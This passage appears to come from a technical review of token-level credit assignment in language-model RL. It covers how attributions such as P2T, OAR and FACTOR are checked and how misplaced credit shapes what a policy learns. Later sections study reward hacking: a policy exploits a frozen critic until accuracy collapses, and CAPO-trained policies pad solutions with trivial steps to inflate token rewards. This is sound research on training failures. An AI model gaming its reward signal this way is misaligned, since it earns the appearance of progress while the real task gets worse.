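Token 1 raised the step's score the most, but it gets the heaviest penalty when the sign is ignored and the lightest in the signed version. Wu and colleagues think the signed version did worse in training because its positive and negative terms don't balance within a step. Wrong signs in the estimate could also explain the result. They report only one score for each version, so the 1.2-point difference may be partly due to chance. A test of whether the attributions match the errors should still use the signed influences, because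 the final rewards no longer show which tokens lowered the score.

### Was the estimate checked against real replacements?

Wu and colleagues report no such check. They compare P2T with other methods and vary its settings, but they measure only the accuracy of the trained policy. A policy can improve even if the gradient poorly estimates the effect of replacing a word with a padding token.

A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but replacing a whole token is a large one. Suppose a reward model converts an internal total into a probability, and one token raises that total from 0 to 4. Removing the token lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.50, a drop of 0.48. But the curve is nearly flat at 4, with a slope of 0.018, so the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.07. This error would not change P2T's weights if it shrank every estimate in the step by the same factor, because P2T divides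 each influence by the sum of the influences and the factor cancels. It would not cancel if the curvature differed between tokens. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) shows that when the score curves along the path of the edit, the error of a gradient estimate grows with the square of the edit's size.

Checks on other gradient methods give mixed results. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) tested one on eight maths solutions with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The researchers scaled down one token's internal representation at one layer and measured how much less likely the correct answer became. The median drop was within about 10% of the gradient's prediction, but this covers only the quarter of measurements with the largest effects in each solution. Shrinking a representation at one layer is also a gentler edit than replacing a token.

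*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) checks Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a neutral input to the real one. In ten examples for each of two language models, its attributions correlated less with the effects of real edits when the researchers included every token. They suspect this is because most tokens have attributions near zero, where noise matters more. P2T trains on every token, so a good fit on only the few most influential ones would not be enough.

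Checking P2T itself would take little compute. For each of 100 responses, researchers could replace, one at a time, the ten tokens with the most negative estimates, the ten with the most positive and ten chosen at random. That takes 3,000 runs of the reward model, plus 100 for the original responses. They should report the correlation between estimated and measured influences and how often their signs agree, with separate results for the random tokens. Repeating the test with the end-of-turn token as the replacement would show whether the estimate was poor or whether real replacements with that token also give misleading influences. If running every replacement takes too much compute, researchers could use the method in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026), which combines an estimate that goes beyond the first-order term with exact calculations for the few tokens where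 the estimate is least certain.

### Are prefix scores valid?

Prefix differences need an additional check because they depend on scores for unfinished text. Li and colleagues argue that the reward model needs no retraining, since its scoring layer can take the model's internal state at any token as input. But being able to compute a prefix score doesn't show that the score is meaningful. A response cut off in mid-sentence may be as unlike the reward model's training data as one with words deleted from the middle.

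In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) cut pairs of responses to the same length and tested whether reward models still scored the start of the human-preferred response higher. The models did so for 57% of pairs cut to five tokens and 60% of pairs cut to 50 tokens, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures agree with Nikulkov's results for half-responses.

But the full-response label may be the wrong standard for a short prefix. Xie and colleagues also had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 judge the truncated texts in place of people. The two models' judgments matched the full-response label less than 45% of the time for five-token prefixes and less than 65% of the time for 50-token prefixes. The reward models agreed with these judges on more than 65% of pairs at every length. So the scores of very short prefixes may reflect the text fairly well, even though that text reveals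 little about how the response will end.

A low prefix score can mean different things, depending on how the score is defined. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines a prefix's score as the probability of a correct final answer given the steps so far. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) uses the reward of the best possible continuation. Rashid and colleagues train on pairs of truncated responses that keep the preference label of the full responses. They prove that, with enough data, the difference between two prefix scores gives the probability that one response will be preferred once both are complete.

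A prefix can be scored by its best possible continuation or by the probability that the policy goes on to answer correctly, and these two scores can change by different amounts after the same token. Suppose a policy writes that 17 × 6 is 112. The first score barely falls, because the best possible continuation corrects the mistake at once. The second falls a lot if the policy rarely corrects itself. Researchers should therefore decide what a prefix score is supposed to predict before they test it.

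The size of the scores can also change with position. Xie and colleagues found that the gap between two truncated responses' scores grew with their length. One 13-billion-parameter reward model reached 63% of its largest gap after 15 tokens, while a smaller one reached that point after about 35. A prefix-difference rule might assign less blame to an error in the first few words than to the same error later, because the reward model gives short texts more similar scores.

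Researchers can use the control copies from the planted-error tests to check whether an error caused a fall in the prefix score. If the score falls by 0.7 at a wrong year and by 0.6 at a harmless change in the same place, the error did not cause most of the fall. They should also correct the year and rescore the complete response, because the prefix score may recover by the end.

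## Replacing a token and regenerating the rest

To measure the outcome effect, researchers keep the text before the token and have the policy write the rest many times, both from the original token and from a replacement. They then compare how often the final response is good. In the earlier example, the policy decides in its first line to round every intermediate result. If 25% of continuations from that line reach the correct total, compared with 75% from a line that keeps the decimals, the decision to round lowered the success rate by 50 percentage points.

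### The estimate and its error

The test has two arms, one for each token. In each arm, the policy generates N continuations from the same prefix followed by that arm's token, using the same sampling settings as in training.

- Success rate of an arm: p = successful continuations / N
- Effect of the replacement: p(new) − p(original)
- Standard error: √[ p(new)(1 − p(new))/N + p(original)(1 − p(original))/N ]

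With 32 continuations per arm and a success rate near 0.5, the standard error of the estimated effect is √(0.25/32 + 0.25/32) = 0.125. Suppose 14 of 32 continuations succeed with the original token and 20 of 32 with the new one. The estimated effect is 0.19, but the 95% interval runs from −0.05 to 0.43, so the new token may not have helped. The table shows roughly how many continuations per arm give an 80% chance of detecting an effect when the success rate is near 0.5.

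| True effect | Continuations per arm |
|---|---|
| 0.35 | 32 |
| 0.20 | 98 |
| 0.10 | 390 |
| 0.05 | 1,570 |
| 0.02 | 9,800 |

If researchers score the continuations with a reward model instead of a pass-or-fail check, they compare average scores. The standard error of the difference is the standard deviation of the scores times √(2/N), which is a quarter of a standard deviation for N = 32.

Testing every token of a 300-token response with 32 continuations per arm takes 300 × 2 × 32 = 19,200 continuations. If each continuation averages 150 tokens, the policy must generate about 2.9 million tokens to test one response, while leave-one-out scoring requires no new text.

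Researchers also have to choose what to compare the original token with. They can insert a particular alternative, or they can let the policy choose again from the prefix, which will often produce the same token. Suppose the original token has a probability of 0.9 and leads to success 40% of the time, while the only alternative leads to success 70% of the time. Inserting the alternative raises the success rate by 30 points, but letting the policy choose again raises it by only 3 points, to 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 70% = 43%. The original token's true advantage, which training tries to estimate, is therefore −3 points. The 30-point difference is what the policy would gain by switching tokens. *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (2026) uses the first kind of comparison. It measures differences in success between candidate tokens after the same prefix and examines whether a linear probe can read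 those differences from the model's internal state.

### Most single tokens have small effects

*CreditFilter* (Zhao, Xie et al., 2026) proves a limit on the average size of these effects. It defines a position's forking value as the variance of the success probability across the tokens the policy might choose there. Over a whole response, the expected forking values add up to V(1 − V), where V is the policy's success rate on the prompt. If V is 0.5, the total is 0.25, which averages 0.00083 per token in a 300-token response. That corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Detecting an effect of that size at one token would take about 4,700 continuations per arm.

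However, the effects vary across tokens. Zhao and colleagues measured them in a base model with 8 billion parameters, ranking each response's tokens by entropy, which measures how uncertain the policy was about the next token. In correct responses, the average forking value was 0.0082 for the most uncertain 0.25% of tokens, a standard deviation of about 9 points, but only 0.0006, or 2.5 points, for tokens ranked between 2.5% and 3.75%. These are averages, so a few positions may matter much more. The measurement required 3.58 million continuations and 2.97 billion generated tokens.

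Zhao and colleagues estimate the square of a success rate as the share of pairs of different continuations in which both succeed. Squaring the difference between two measured success rates would have overstated the forking values, because sampling noise adds to the result. If two tokens both lead to success exactly half the time, 32 continuations of each give an average squared difference of 0.0156 from noise alone, almost twice the forking value measured at the most uncertain tokens.

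An evaluator can test an attribution by averaging the effect over many tokens, without measuring each one precisely. With 1,000 low-scoring tokens and four continuations per arm, the sampling error of the average effect is about 0.011. The evaluator can compare that average with the one for randomly chosen tokens from the same responses. For a fixed number of continuations, testing more tokens is usually better than testing each one more precisely.

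### Searching for the token where success drops

Some researchers instead look for individual tokens with large effects. In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) estimated the success rate after every token of 1,610 maths solutions, using 64 continuations at each position. They called a token a cliff if the success rate fell by more than 0.1 plus 1.645 standard errors. This took 4,047 GPU-hours, or about 2.5 per solution, even though they stopped early when the success rate had stayed at zero for 20 tokens.

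They then checked the first cliff in each failed solution with new continuations, because the largest of several hundred noisy drops usually looks larger than it is. For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school maths problems, 60% of new continuations that started just before the cliff token succeeded, compared with 23% of those that started just after it, which shows that many of the first cliffs were real.

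Other cliffs were probably sampling noise. Depending on the model, between 9% and 48% of cliffs fell on tokens that the policy chose with a probability above 99%. The chance of success before a token is the average of the chances after each possible next token, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, so choosing a token with 99% of the weight can't lower it by more than one percentage point. A drop had to be at least 18 points to count as a cliff. When the chance of success is near 0.5, noise would push a token with no effect past that threshold about once in 360 tries, and a long solution has many more than 360 tokens.

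### The decisive token may not be the wrong one

In one of Ko and colleagues' examples, the cliff is an obvious error. A model factorizes 1,092 as 2 × 2 × 7 × 7 × 13, where the first 7 should be a 3. The model's chance of success drops sharply at that 7, and an annotator would mark the same token.

In another example, from a competition problem, the estimated success rate falls from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at a later one. Neither token contains the actual arithmetic error, a wrong value of 443. The model then writes "But wait" and starts correcting its arithmetic. The estimated success rate rises to 0.80, and the final answer is right. Of the 358 solutions with at least one cliff, 32.4% still reached the correct answer.

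One reason the decisive token can differ from the one a human marks is that the policy can correct its own errors, as when it writes 17 × 6 = 112 and corrects it in the next line.

A wrong answer can become almost certain before the policy writes anything false. Suppose a question asks for the number of possible teams, and the policy starts by counting the orders in which people could be chosen. Every multiplication is correct, and the first false statement is the total at the end. However, the chance of a correct answer fell earlier, at the word that introduced the ordered count. By the time the policy reaches the total, it writes the wrong number almost every time, so resampling the total rarely changes the answer. Inserting the correct total would fix it. An annotator who marks the total as the error therefore agrees with the comparison that inserts the correct total, but not with the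 one that resamples from the policy.

A token's effect on the outcome also depends on the policy. If training teaches the policy to check its arithmetic, writing 112 affects the outcome less, but the human label stays the same. The continuations should therefore come from the checkpoint whose credit is being tested.

### A one-continuation oracle

A test that takes less compute uses a single continuation for each token. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, used such a test to check their method, OAR, which weights each token's GRPO advantage by how much the token influences the model's final answer. One version, OAR-P, replaces each token with a padding token, leaves the rest of the response unchanged, and measures the change in the model's probabilities for the answer. A faster version, OAR-G,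 estimates this influence from a gradient.

Their reference, which they call the Oracle, works as follows:

1. Take a solution with a correct final answer.
2. Replace one token with the policy's second most probable choice at that position.
3. Let the policy finish the solution greedily, always taking the most probable next token.
4. Mark the original token as causal if the new final answer is wrong.

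For 500 solutions, Li, Kang and colleagues ranked the tokens by each credit signal and measured recall, the share of causal tokens among the top-ranked ones. A random ranking would put 10% of the causal tokens in the top 10%. They plot the recall curves but don't give the values in the text. OAR-P had the highest recall at every cut-off, followed by OAR-G, and both were well above entropy. They also tried three ways of measuring the change in the answer. The one with the highest recall gave the highest accuracy after training, 78.4% on MATH500, compared with 78.0% and 77.3% for the others.

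This is better evidence than a coloured example, because the oracle regenerates the text and OAR-P doesn't. But every solution in the test is correct, so the oracle marks tokens whose replacement would break a right answer, and the test doesn't show whether OAR finds the cause of a failure. For a failed solution, the useful test is whether replacing a token corrects the answer.

The second most probable token may also be one the policy would almost never choose. If the policy gives 102 a probability of 99.9% after "17 × 6 =", the oracle still forces another number and may mark 102 as causal. 102 matters a great deal to the answer, but its advantage is close to zero. Where the policy is unsure, one greedy continuation can turn a small difference in success into a yes-or-no label. The oracle follows a stricter test from *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token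 Fine-Tuning* (2025), which tries several alternatives and marks a token as critical only if all the reasonable ones fail.

Li, Kang and colleagues also trained policies with each kind of credit. In the random-credit arm, each token got a weight drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The table shows the average benchmark scores.

| Credit | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
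| Uniform (GRPO) | 51.3 | 57.3 | 47.8 |
| Random weights | 51.1 | 56.8 | 47.8 |
| Entropy | 52.5 | 57.9 | 48.9 |
| OAR-G | 53.2 | 59.2 | 49.2 |
| OAR-P | 53.7 | 59.5 | 49.7 |

Random weights did no better than uniform credit on any of the three models, so unequal weights alone don't explain OAR's gain of about two points. But the random weights were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, while OAR's weights run from 0 to 3 before rescaling and can concentrate credit in a way the random ones don't. A control that shuffled OAR's own weights among the tokens would remove that difference.

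Like P2T, OAR ignores the direction of a token's influence, so in a failed solution it can heavily penalize a token that made the correct answer more likely. High recall against the oracle doesn't rule this out, because the oracle only measures whether a token matters.

### Replacing high-credit words in an agent's actions

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Much, Then Where*, tested token credit in agents that act over many turns. Their method, FACTOR, gives each action a credit and then divides it among the action's tokens. It uses a frozen copy of the policy to recalculate each token's probability given the environment's reply to the action. When the action's credit is positive, tokens that became more probable get a larger share of it; when the credit is negative, tokens that became less probable do.

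The test used ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. Ma and colleagues sampled 500 actions with positive credit and 500 with negative credit, and split each action's tokens into quarters by their share of the credit. They replaced the top quarter with random words of the same part of speech and similar frequency, then let the policy continue the game. They did the same for the bottom quarter, running one continuation per replacement. They measured the gap as the average return after replacing the top quarter minus the average return after replacing the bottom quarter. If the credit is on the right tokens, the gap should be negative for actions with positive credit and positive for actions with negative credit.

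They repeated the analysis twice, first grouping tokens by surprisal, then grouping them by credit but comparing only tokens of similar surprisal. Here, AUC measures how well the change in return distinguishes replacements of high-ranked tokens from replacements of low-ranked ones. This differs from the within-response AUC used for error labels.

| Grouping | Good actions: gap (points) | AUC | Bad actions: gap (points) | AUC |
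|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned credit | −13.7 | 0.65 | +7.9 | 0.60 |
| Surprisal | −4.8 | 0.53 | +2.3 | 0.52 |
| Assigned credit, surprisal matched | −10.2 | 0.62 | +6.1 | 0.58 |

The surprisal control matters because FACTOR's credit is partly tied to surprisal by construction. A token's log-probability can rise only to zero, so the rise cannot exceed the token's surprisal. In a good action, only a surprising token can become much more probable. Surprising tokens also tend to be where the policy makes a choice, such as which object to pick up, and replacing them would hurt performance regardless of their credit. Without the control, the −13.7 might have meant only that FACTOR finds tokens the policy is uncertain about, which the policy's own probabilities already identify without FACTOR.

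*Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) gives another reason to be cautious about assigning credit based on such shifts in probability. In maths solutions, giving the model extra information caused large shifts mostly on words like "But", "So" and "Wait", which other words could easily replace. The 100 tokens that most often became more probable and the 100 that most often became less probable had 72 to 80 tokens in common, depending on the information given.

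FACTOR's gap shrank by about a quarter after matching. With 500 actions per arm, the standard error of each gap is at most about 3.2 points if the actions are independent and every game either succeeds or fails. The surprisal gap of −4.8 could therefore be chance, but FACTOR's gap of −10.2 is hard to explain by chance. The real uncertainty is larger because the actions come from only 134 games. However, the unmatched gap for good actions was negative in all three training runs, ranging from −11.3 to −15.8.

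The AUCs are harder to interpret. When the original games all succeed and the result is pass or fail, a gap of 13.7 points gives an AUC of about 0.57, not 0.65, so the gap is safer to rely on.

Ma and colleagues warn that verbs and object nouns tend to have high credit and a large effect on the outcome. Replacing "apple" in "pick up apple" with a random noun will often ruin the action, so a rule that gave all the credit to objects might also pass this test. Random words also differ from the alternatives the policy would produce. A follow-up could replace only object nouns, using other objects to which the policy assigns high probability, and check whether the gap remains.

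### Checking learned value estimates

Sampled continuations can also be used to check estimates of success that take less compute. The value network in PPO predicts the final reward from a partial response. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) checked these predictions during maths training. They sampled 256 continuations at each reasoning step and used the success rate as the true value. They also tested their own method's estimate, which is the average reward of nine continuations.

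A prediction counted as correct if it was within 0.05 of the reference. For a policy with 7 billion parameters, the value network's accuracy started low and rose to 65%, while the nine-continuation estimate was correct 70% to 90% of the time. Nine samples can be this accurate because many steps have a success rate close to 0 or 1. At a true value of 0.5, nine continuations can never come within 0.05, because the nearest possible results are 4/9 and 5/9.

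Kazemnejad and colleagues' ranking test is more relevant to credit. They sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether each method gave the highest value to the best one. The value network's accuracy was close to chance (20%) for most of training. Yet it explained 70% to 90% of the variance in returns, so it looked well trained by the usual measure of fit. A network might explain that much variance largely by telling easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help it choose between two next steps of the same solution.

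Later work has produced better value networks. In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) let the network read other responses to the same prompt, together with their rewards. They compared its predictions with the average reward of eight continuations at nine points in each of 16 responses. Its error was 0.08 in the first third of the response, 0.12 in the middle third and 0.02 in the last third, compared with 0.17, 0.29 and 0.05 for a plain value network. If these are squared errors, as the paper describes them, the plain network did worse in the middle third than a constant prediction of 0.5, whose squared error can't exceed 0.25. Eight continuations give only a rough reference, since sampling noise can add 0.03 to a squared error.

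In one example from Manvi and colleagues, the predicted value falls when the model commits to a wrong formula for counting permutations, before it gives the final answer. In another, the value rises after the model retracts a wrong answer and writes the right one. Human labels and outcome effects can diverge in such cases, but the paper shows only four of them. Its numerical test covers widely spaced points, not the differences between neighbouring tokens that would be used as credit.

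Training results give indirect evidence about those differences. When each token's advantage was only the change in predicted value, accuracy on the AIME 2025 maths competition was 29.3% with the new network and 11.5% with the plain one. When the advantage relied mainly on the final reward, accuracy was 16.6% with the new network and 17.3% with the plain one.

Ma and colleagues checked the credit of whole actions in a similar way. FACTOR computes this credit from a value network trained on sampled continuations. The credit's sign matched that of a separate estimate from 16 continuations 84.2% of the time. Agreement rose from 76.8% early in the measured period to 89.2% late in it.

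The same check would work for a reward model's prefix scores. Nikulkov's retrained model, for example, should predict the average final score of responses that continue from a prefix. An evaluator could take ten prefixes from each of 100 responses, sample 64 continuations of each prefix, and have the reward model score all 64,000 complete responses. Correlating the prefix scores with the average final scores of their continuations would test the predictions. To test the credit assigned to individual tokens, the evaluator could choose some of the prefixes in pairs, one ending just before a low-scoring token and one just after it, and compare the predicted drop in score with the measured drop.

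## When misplaced credit changes what the policy learns

Whether a wrong attribution does harm depends on how training uses it. In some setups its effect cancels out on average, while in others the policy learns a persistent behavior from it.

### When wrong credit cancels out

In the simplest policy-gradient method, a token's advantage is its reward-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that token to the end of the response. The sum leaves out earlier rewards because the token can't have affected them.

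Write R_t for the score of the prefix that ends at token t, and R_T for the final score. Under the prefix-difference rule, the reward-to-go of token t is

(R_t − R_{t−1}) + (R_{t+1} − R_t) + … + (R_T − R_{T−1}) = R_T − R_{t−1}.

All the scores in between cancel. In the four-token example from earlier, whose final score was 0.1, this gives:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
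| Score of the text before it | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Token's reward | +0.3 | −0.1 | −0.7 | +0.4 |
| Reward-to-go | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.4 |

The third token has the lowest attribution, but in this sample the second gets the largest negative advantage.

The one intermediate score left, R_{t−1}, scores only the text before token t, so it is the same whichever token the policy chooses for position t. This makes it a baseline, and subtracting it doesn't change the expected update. Its average contribution over the possible tokens y is −R_{t−1} × Σ π(y) ∇log π(y), which equals −R_{t−1} × ∇Σ π(y). The probabilities π(y) always sum to 1, so this gradient is zero.

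A reward model could therefore give nonsense scores to every partial response without changing the expected update, but the individual updates would be noisier. Suppose the policy chooses between two tokens with equal probability, the final score is always 0, and the reward model wrongly gives the preceding text a score of 5. The advantage is then −5 for either token. If the policy writes the first token, the update lowers that token's logit (the number that the network converts into a probability) by 2.5 per unit of step size, and if it writes the second, the update raises the first token's logit by the same amount. These changes average out over many samples, but they slow training. A prefix score close to the expected final score would make them smaller.

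This helps explain why the prefix-difference rule of Li and colleagues still beat ordinary RLHF after they added random noise to the token rewards and kept the total fixed. It also fits their finding that redistribution helped PPO more than REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). RLOO compares a response's total reward with the average total of other responses to the same prompt. Redistribution changes each total only by the prompt's score, which the comparison cancels out, so RLOO in its usual form should gain nothing. On a question-answering dataset, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, GPT-4 preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting model's in 36.0% of cases with plain RLOO and 42.0% with redistribution. With PPO, redistribution raised the figure from 33.5% to 59.5%.

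Li and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to RLOO's dependence on the quality and diversity of its samples. The algebra gives a simpler reason, but it doesn't explain the remaining 6 points, which may be due to chance or to an implementation that differs from the usual form.

### Choices that stop it from cancelling

Discounting multiplies each later reward by a factor γ, below 1, for every token of delay, so the intermediate scores no longer cancel. The discounted sum from token t onward equals a weighted average of R_t through R_T, minus R_{t−1}. For the first token of a 300-token response with γ = 0.99, the final score gets only 5% of the weight in that average. The other 95% goes to the scores of partial responses, which depend on that token and may be wrong.

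The standard remedy is to define the token's reward as γR_t − R_{t−1}. Li and colleagues use this form to prove that redistribution preserves the best policy, but they train with the plain difference, R_t − R_{t−1}. The two are equal only when γ is 1, which is the value they use to compute the return.

A learned critic, such as PPO's value network, replaces part of the sum with a prediction. PPO usually uses the rewards of the next several tokens and the critic's prediction for the rest. With an exact critic, the prefix scores cancel again, because the critic predicts the final score minus the current prefix score. Li and colleagues also assume an exact critic in their proof.

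Real critics are far from exact at the start of training. If the critic predicts zero everywhere and PPO looks only one token ahead, the advantage of the third token is its raw attribution, −0.7. Much of PPO's larger gain probably came from this effect, since good prefix scores give the policy a useful signal before the critic has learned anything. Bad prefix scores would push the policy in the wrong direction until the critic learned to correct for them.

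**Weights that multiply the advantage** are common in methods such as OAR, described earlier. A weight that depends only on the text before a token changes the size of the step at that position but not its expected direction. But most methods compute their weights from the finished response, so the weights also depend on the token itself and everything after it.

Attention-based credit has this problem even when training adds up all the later rewards. The sum from token t onward is the final score times the share of attention on those tokens, and token t can change both the score and the share. Li and colleagues found that attention-based credit did worse than ordinary PPO on the question-answering data, where GPT-4 preferred its answers in 28.5% of cases, compared with 33.5% for PPO. On summaries, with the same base model, GPT-4 rated it better than PPO (60.5% compared with 56.5%), but the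 reward model rated it worse.

| What multiplies the update of token t | What wrong credit does to the expected update |
|---|---|
| Sum of all later prefix differences, no discounting | Nothing; it only adds noise |
| The same sum with discounting | Wrong scores of later prefixes distort it |
| The next few rewards plus an exact critic | Nothing |
| The next few rewards plus an inexact critic | Whatever the critic hasn't learned to cancel distorts it |
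| The token's own reward | The whole error distorts it |
| The response's advantage times a weight | It distorts it, unless the weight depends only on earlier text |

### How a useless token becomes a habit

Suppose a policy starts every response with either "Certainly" or "Sure", each with probability 1/2, and the choice has no effect on anything else. Each response independently succeeds with probability 1/2, and its advantage is +1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. A faulty rule gives "Certainly" a weight of 2 when the response succeeds and 0 when it fails. "Sure" always gets a weight of 1.

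When "Certainly" has a probability of 1/2, writing it pushes its logit by half of the weighted advantage, and writing "Sure" instead pushes that logit by half of the weighted advantage in the opposite direction.

| Opening | Outcome | Weight × advantage | Push on the logit of "Certainly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly | Success | +2 | +1.0 |
| Certainly | Failure | 0 | 0 |
| Sure | Success | +1 | −0.5 |
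| Sure | Failure | −1 | +0.5 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the average push is +0.25 per unit of step size. Under uniform credit, the first two rows would be +0.5 and −0.5, and the average would be zero. With a step size of 0.01, the faulty weights would raise the probability of "Certainly" from 50% to 90% in about 660 average updates.

The usual penalty for moving away from the reference model may not prevent this. If the penalty has a coefficient of 0.1 and the reference model is also split evenly, the penalty balances the reward only when "Certainly" has a probability above 99.99%.

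A rule that keeps the average weight at 1 can still cause the drift, because the average weight is 1 for both openings. The drift happens because the weight depends on the outcome for only one of them. If both openings got weights of 2 and 0, the pushes would cancel. An attention-based weight could produce the uneven pattern if the reward model attends to a confident opening in good responses and to the mistake in bad ones.

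The same weights can even reinforce a token that makes success less likely. Suppose "Certainly" lowers the success rate from 50% to 40%, and the advantage is the reward (1 or 0) minus the average of 0.45. On average, uniform credit pushes the logit of "Certainly" by −0.025, while the faulty weights push it by almost +0.10.

Researchers don't need error labels to look for this in training logs. For each common token at a given point, they can compare the average of weight times advantage with the average advantage. For "Certainly" in the original example, these averages are 1 and 0.

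### A frozen critic that the policy exploited

*Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* reports the clearest collapse. The policy was the 105-million-parameter flow model described earlier, trained on Game24 by following the gradient of the critic's predicted success. The researchers normally retrained the critic's final layers on fresh responses after every policy update, but in a comparison run they left the critic fixed.

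| | Critic refitted | Critic frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Best held-out accuracy | 58.2% | 49.3% |
| Final held-out accuracy | 57.5% | 0.5% |

The starting policy scored 44.0%, so the frozen critic helped at first. But between updates 250 and 1,500, its predicted log-odds of success on the training batch rose from about 3 (a 95% chance) to over 80 (practical certainty), while the true success rate on that batch fell from 78% to 0%.

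Tests of the critic before training showed no sign of the collapse. The critic's predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with the outcome, and it did better than chance in the corruption test described earlier. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* reports that training the critic on more responses beforehand didn't prevent the collapse.

Another experiment in the same work suggests that tests on a fixed policy can miss differences that matter in training. The researchers compared the position-by-position critic with one that averages the internal features of all positions to make a single prediction. On the same states, the two were about equally accurate and implied similar updates (cosine similarity 0.83 to 0.90), yet the policies trained with them reached 58.2% and 51.2%. When the researchers swapped the critics after 250 updates, each policy ended at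 the level typical of its new critic.

Refitting only works if the critic can still distinguish success from failure. The researchers checked this every ten updates on the 256 newest states and trained the critic further if its AUC fell below 0.9. With a critic that started from random weights, the policy never exceeded its starting accuracy and ended at 4.1%.

This setup makes exploitation unusually easy because the policy follows the critic's gradient directly, the true pass-or-fail result reaches it only through the critic, and no penalty keeps it near its starting point. Ordinary RLHF has such a penalty and uses only the scores of responses the policy has sampled, so a similar failure would probably be slower, although RLHF normally keeps its reward model frozen too.

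### Correct steps that don't lead anywhere

Policies can exploit token rewards even when the labels are correct. *CAPO* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used a 72-billion-parameter language model to list the wrong steps in maths solutions. Each token's reward was C if the final answer was right and 0 otherwise, with P subtracted if the token was in a wrong step. *CAPO* standardized these rewards across all tokens of the sampled solutions and used them directly as advantages, without summing later rewards, so the baseline argument doesn't apply.

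With C = 2 and P = 5, the policy's solutions grew longer and the average reward per token rose, while accuracy fell. Xie and colleagues conclude that the policy had learned to write long, simple, correct steps.

Padding can raise a solution's average reward per token without fixing its errors. Suppose a 200-token solution reaches the right answer but has a flawed step of 100 tokens. Its average reward is 2 − 5 × 100/200 = −0.5. If the policy adds 300 tokens of trivial but correct steps, the average rises to 2 − 5 × 100/500 = +1.0, although the flaw is still there. Padding can also be reinforced in failed solutions, because a token in a correct step gets a reward of 0, which gives it a positive advantage whenever the average over all the sampled tokens is negative.

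The table gives the average over three maths benchmarks for a 1.5-billion-parameter model at four penalty sizes, with C = 2 throughout.

| Penalty P | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy (%) | 29.3 | 30.2 | 29.5 | 26.2 |

The model averaged 29.9 before reinforcement learning, so training with the largest penalty made it worse. The other three settings scored within a point of one another, too close to rank with confidence. Xie and colleagues recommend keeping C above P, so that every token in a solution with the right answer gets more reward than any token in one with a wrong answer.

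They also think step feedback is less useful early in training, when a weak policy's correct steps often don't lead to a correct answer. Later, when many solutions reach the right answer, step feedback separates those with sound reasoning from the rest.

A rising token reward with flat or falling accuracy is the warning sign, so researchers should plot both during training. Longer solutions alone don't show that there is a problem, because with a 7-billion-parameter model this method also produced longer solutions than GRPO, but accuracy rose.

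### Penalties and bonuses that aren't balanced

In *BALTO*, Li and colleagues argue for their design by warning of two opposite problems with token feedback on factual text. If training only penalizes unsupported tokens, the policy may write shorter, less informative answers. If every supported token earns a fixed bonus, the policy may pad answers with true but pointless statements.

If each unsupported token gets −1 and each supported token gets +1, an answer with eight unsupported tokens and 100 supported ones totals +92, and adding another 100 tokens of safe facts would raise the total to +192. *BALTO* instead divides the eight points of penalty among the supported tokens as a bonus of +0.08 each, so the total is zero. An answer with no errors gets no credit, which removes the reward for adding more true claims.

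Under this balance, a supported claim gets a bonus only when the answer also contains an error, so the rule can slightly favour claims that lead to mistakes. Suppose one true claim leads to eight unsupported tokens half the time, and an alternative claim never does. If each answer has 100 supported tokens, the first claim's average advantage is +0.04 and the second's is 0.

The penalties on the mistakes themselves are much larger, which probably limits the damage. Li and colleagues report the highest faithfulness among the methods they compared in all six combinations of model and benchmark. Still, the case shows that the credit on an individual token can have the wrong sign for its effect on the outcome even when the token labels are accurate and the total is zero.

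### A check that goes out of date

Evaluators usually test an attribution at one point in training, but the policy keeps changing. *Se-DPO* suggests how quickly credit can change when it is computed from the policy itself. The method weights each token in DPO by the size of its implied reward and the reference model's uncertainty at that position, and updates the weights throughout training. On a fixed set of responses, only 33.6% of the tokens ranked in the top 20% by credit early in training were still in the top 20% at the end. Two random selections of that size would overlap by about 20%.

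The raw implied rewards changed less, with an overlap of 56% between early and late training. Both figures come from fixed text, so the change is entirely in how the method scores the same tokens. If the policy wrote new responses as it trained, the mistakes in them would change too.

Some of the early disagreement is probably noise. At the start of DPO training, the policy and the reference model are identical and every implied reward is zero, so the first rankings depend on tiny differences. Comparing the middle and end of training would be a better way to test whether a check made after the credit has stabilized would remain valid.

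*Se-DPO* also includes a version that freezes the credit after about 4% of training. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this version's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, was 41.2%, compared with 40.8% for ordinary DPO and 50.6% for the version with updated credit. The signal was still weak when the credit was frozen, so the result doesn't show how much less useful a good attribution becomes when it is no longer updated.

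A frozen reward model assigns the same credit to the same text, but that credit may become less accurate as the policy moves to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. To tell whether the attribution or the policy's text has changed, evaluators can keep the original labelled responses and label a new batch from the current policy. If agreement between the credit and the labels falls on the old responses, the attribution has changed. If it falls only on the new ones, the policy is producing text on which the attribution is less accurate.

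### When an error in the reward helps

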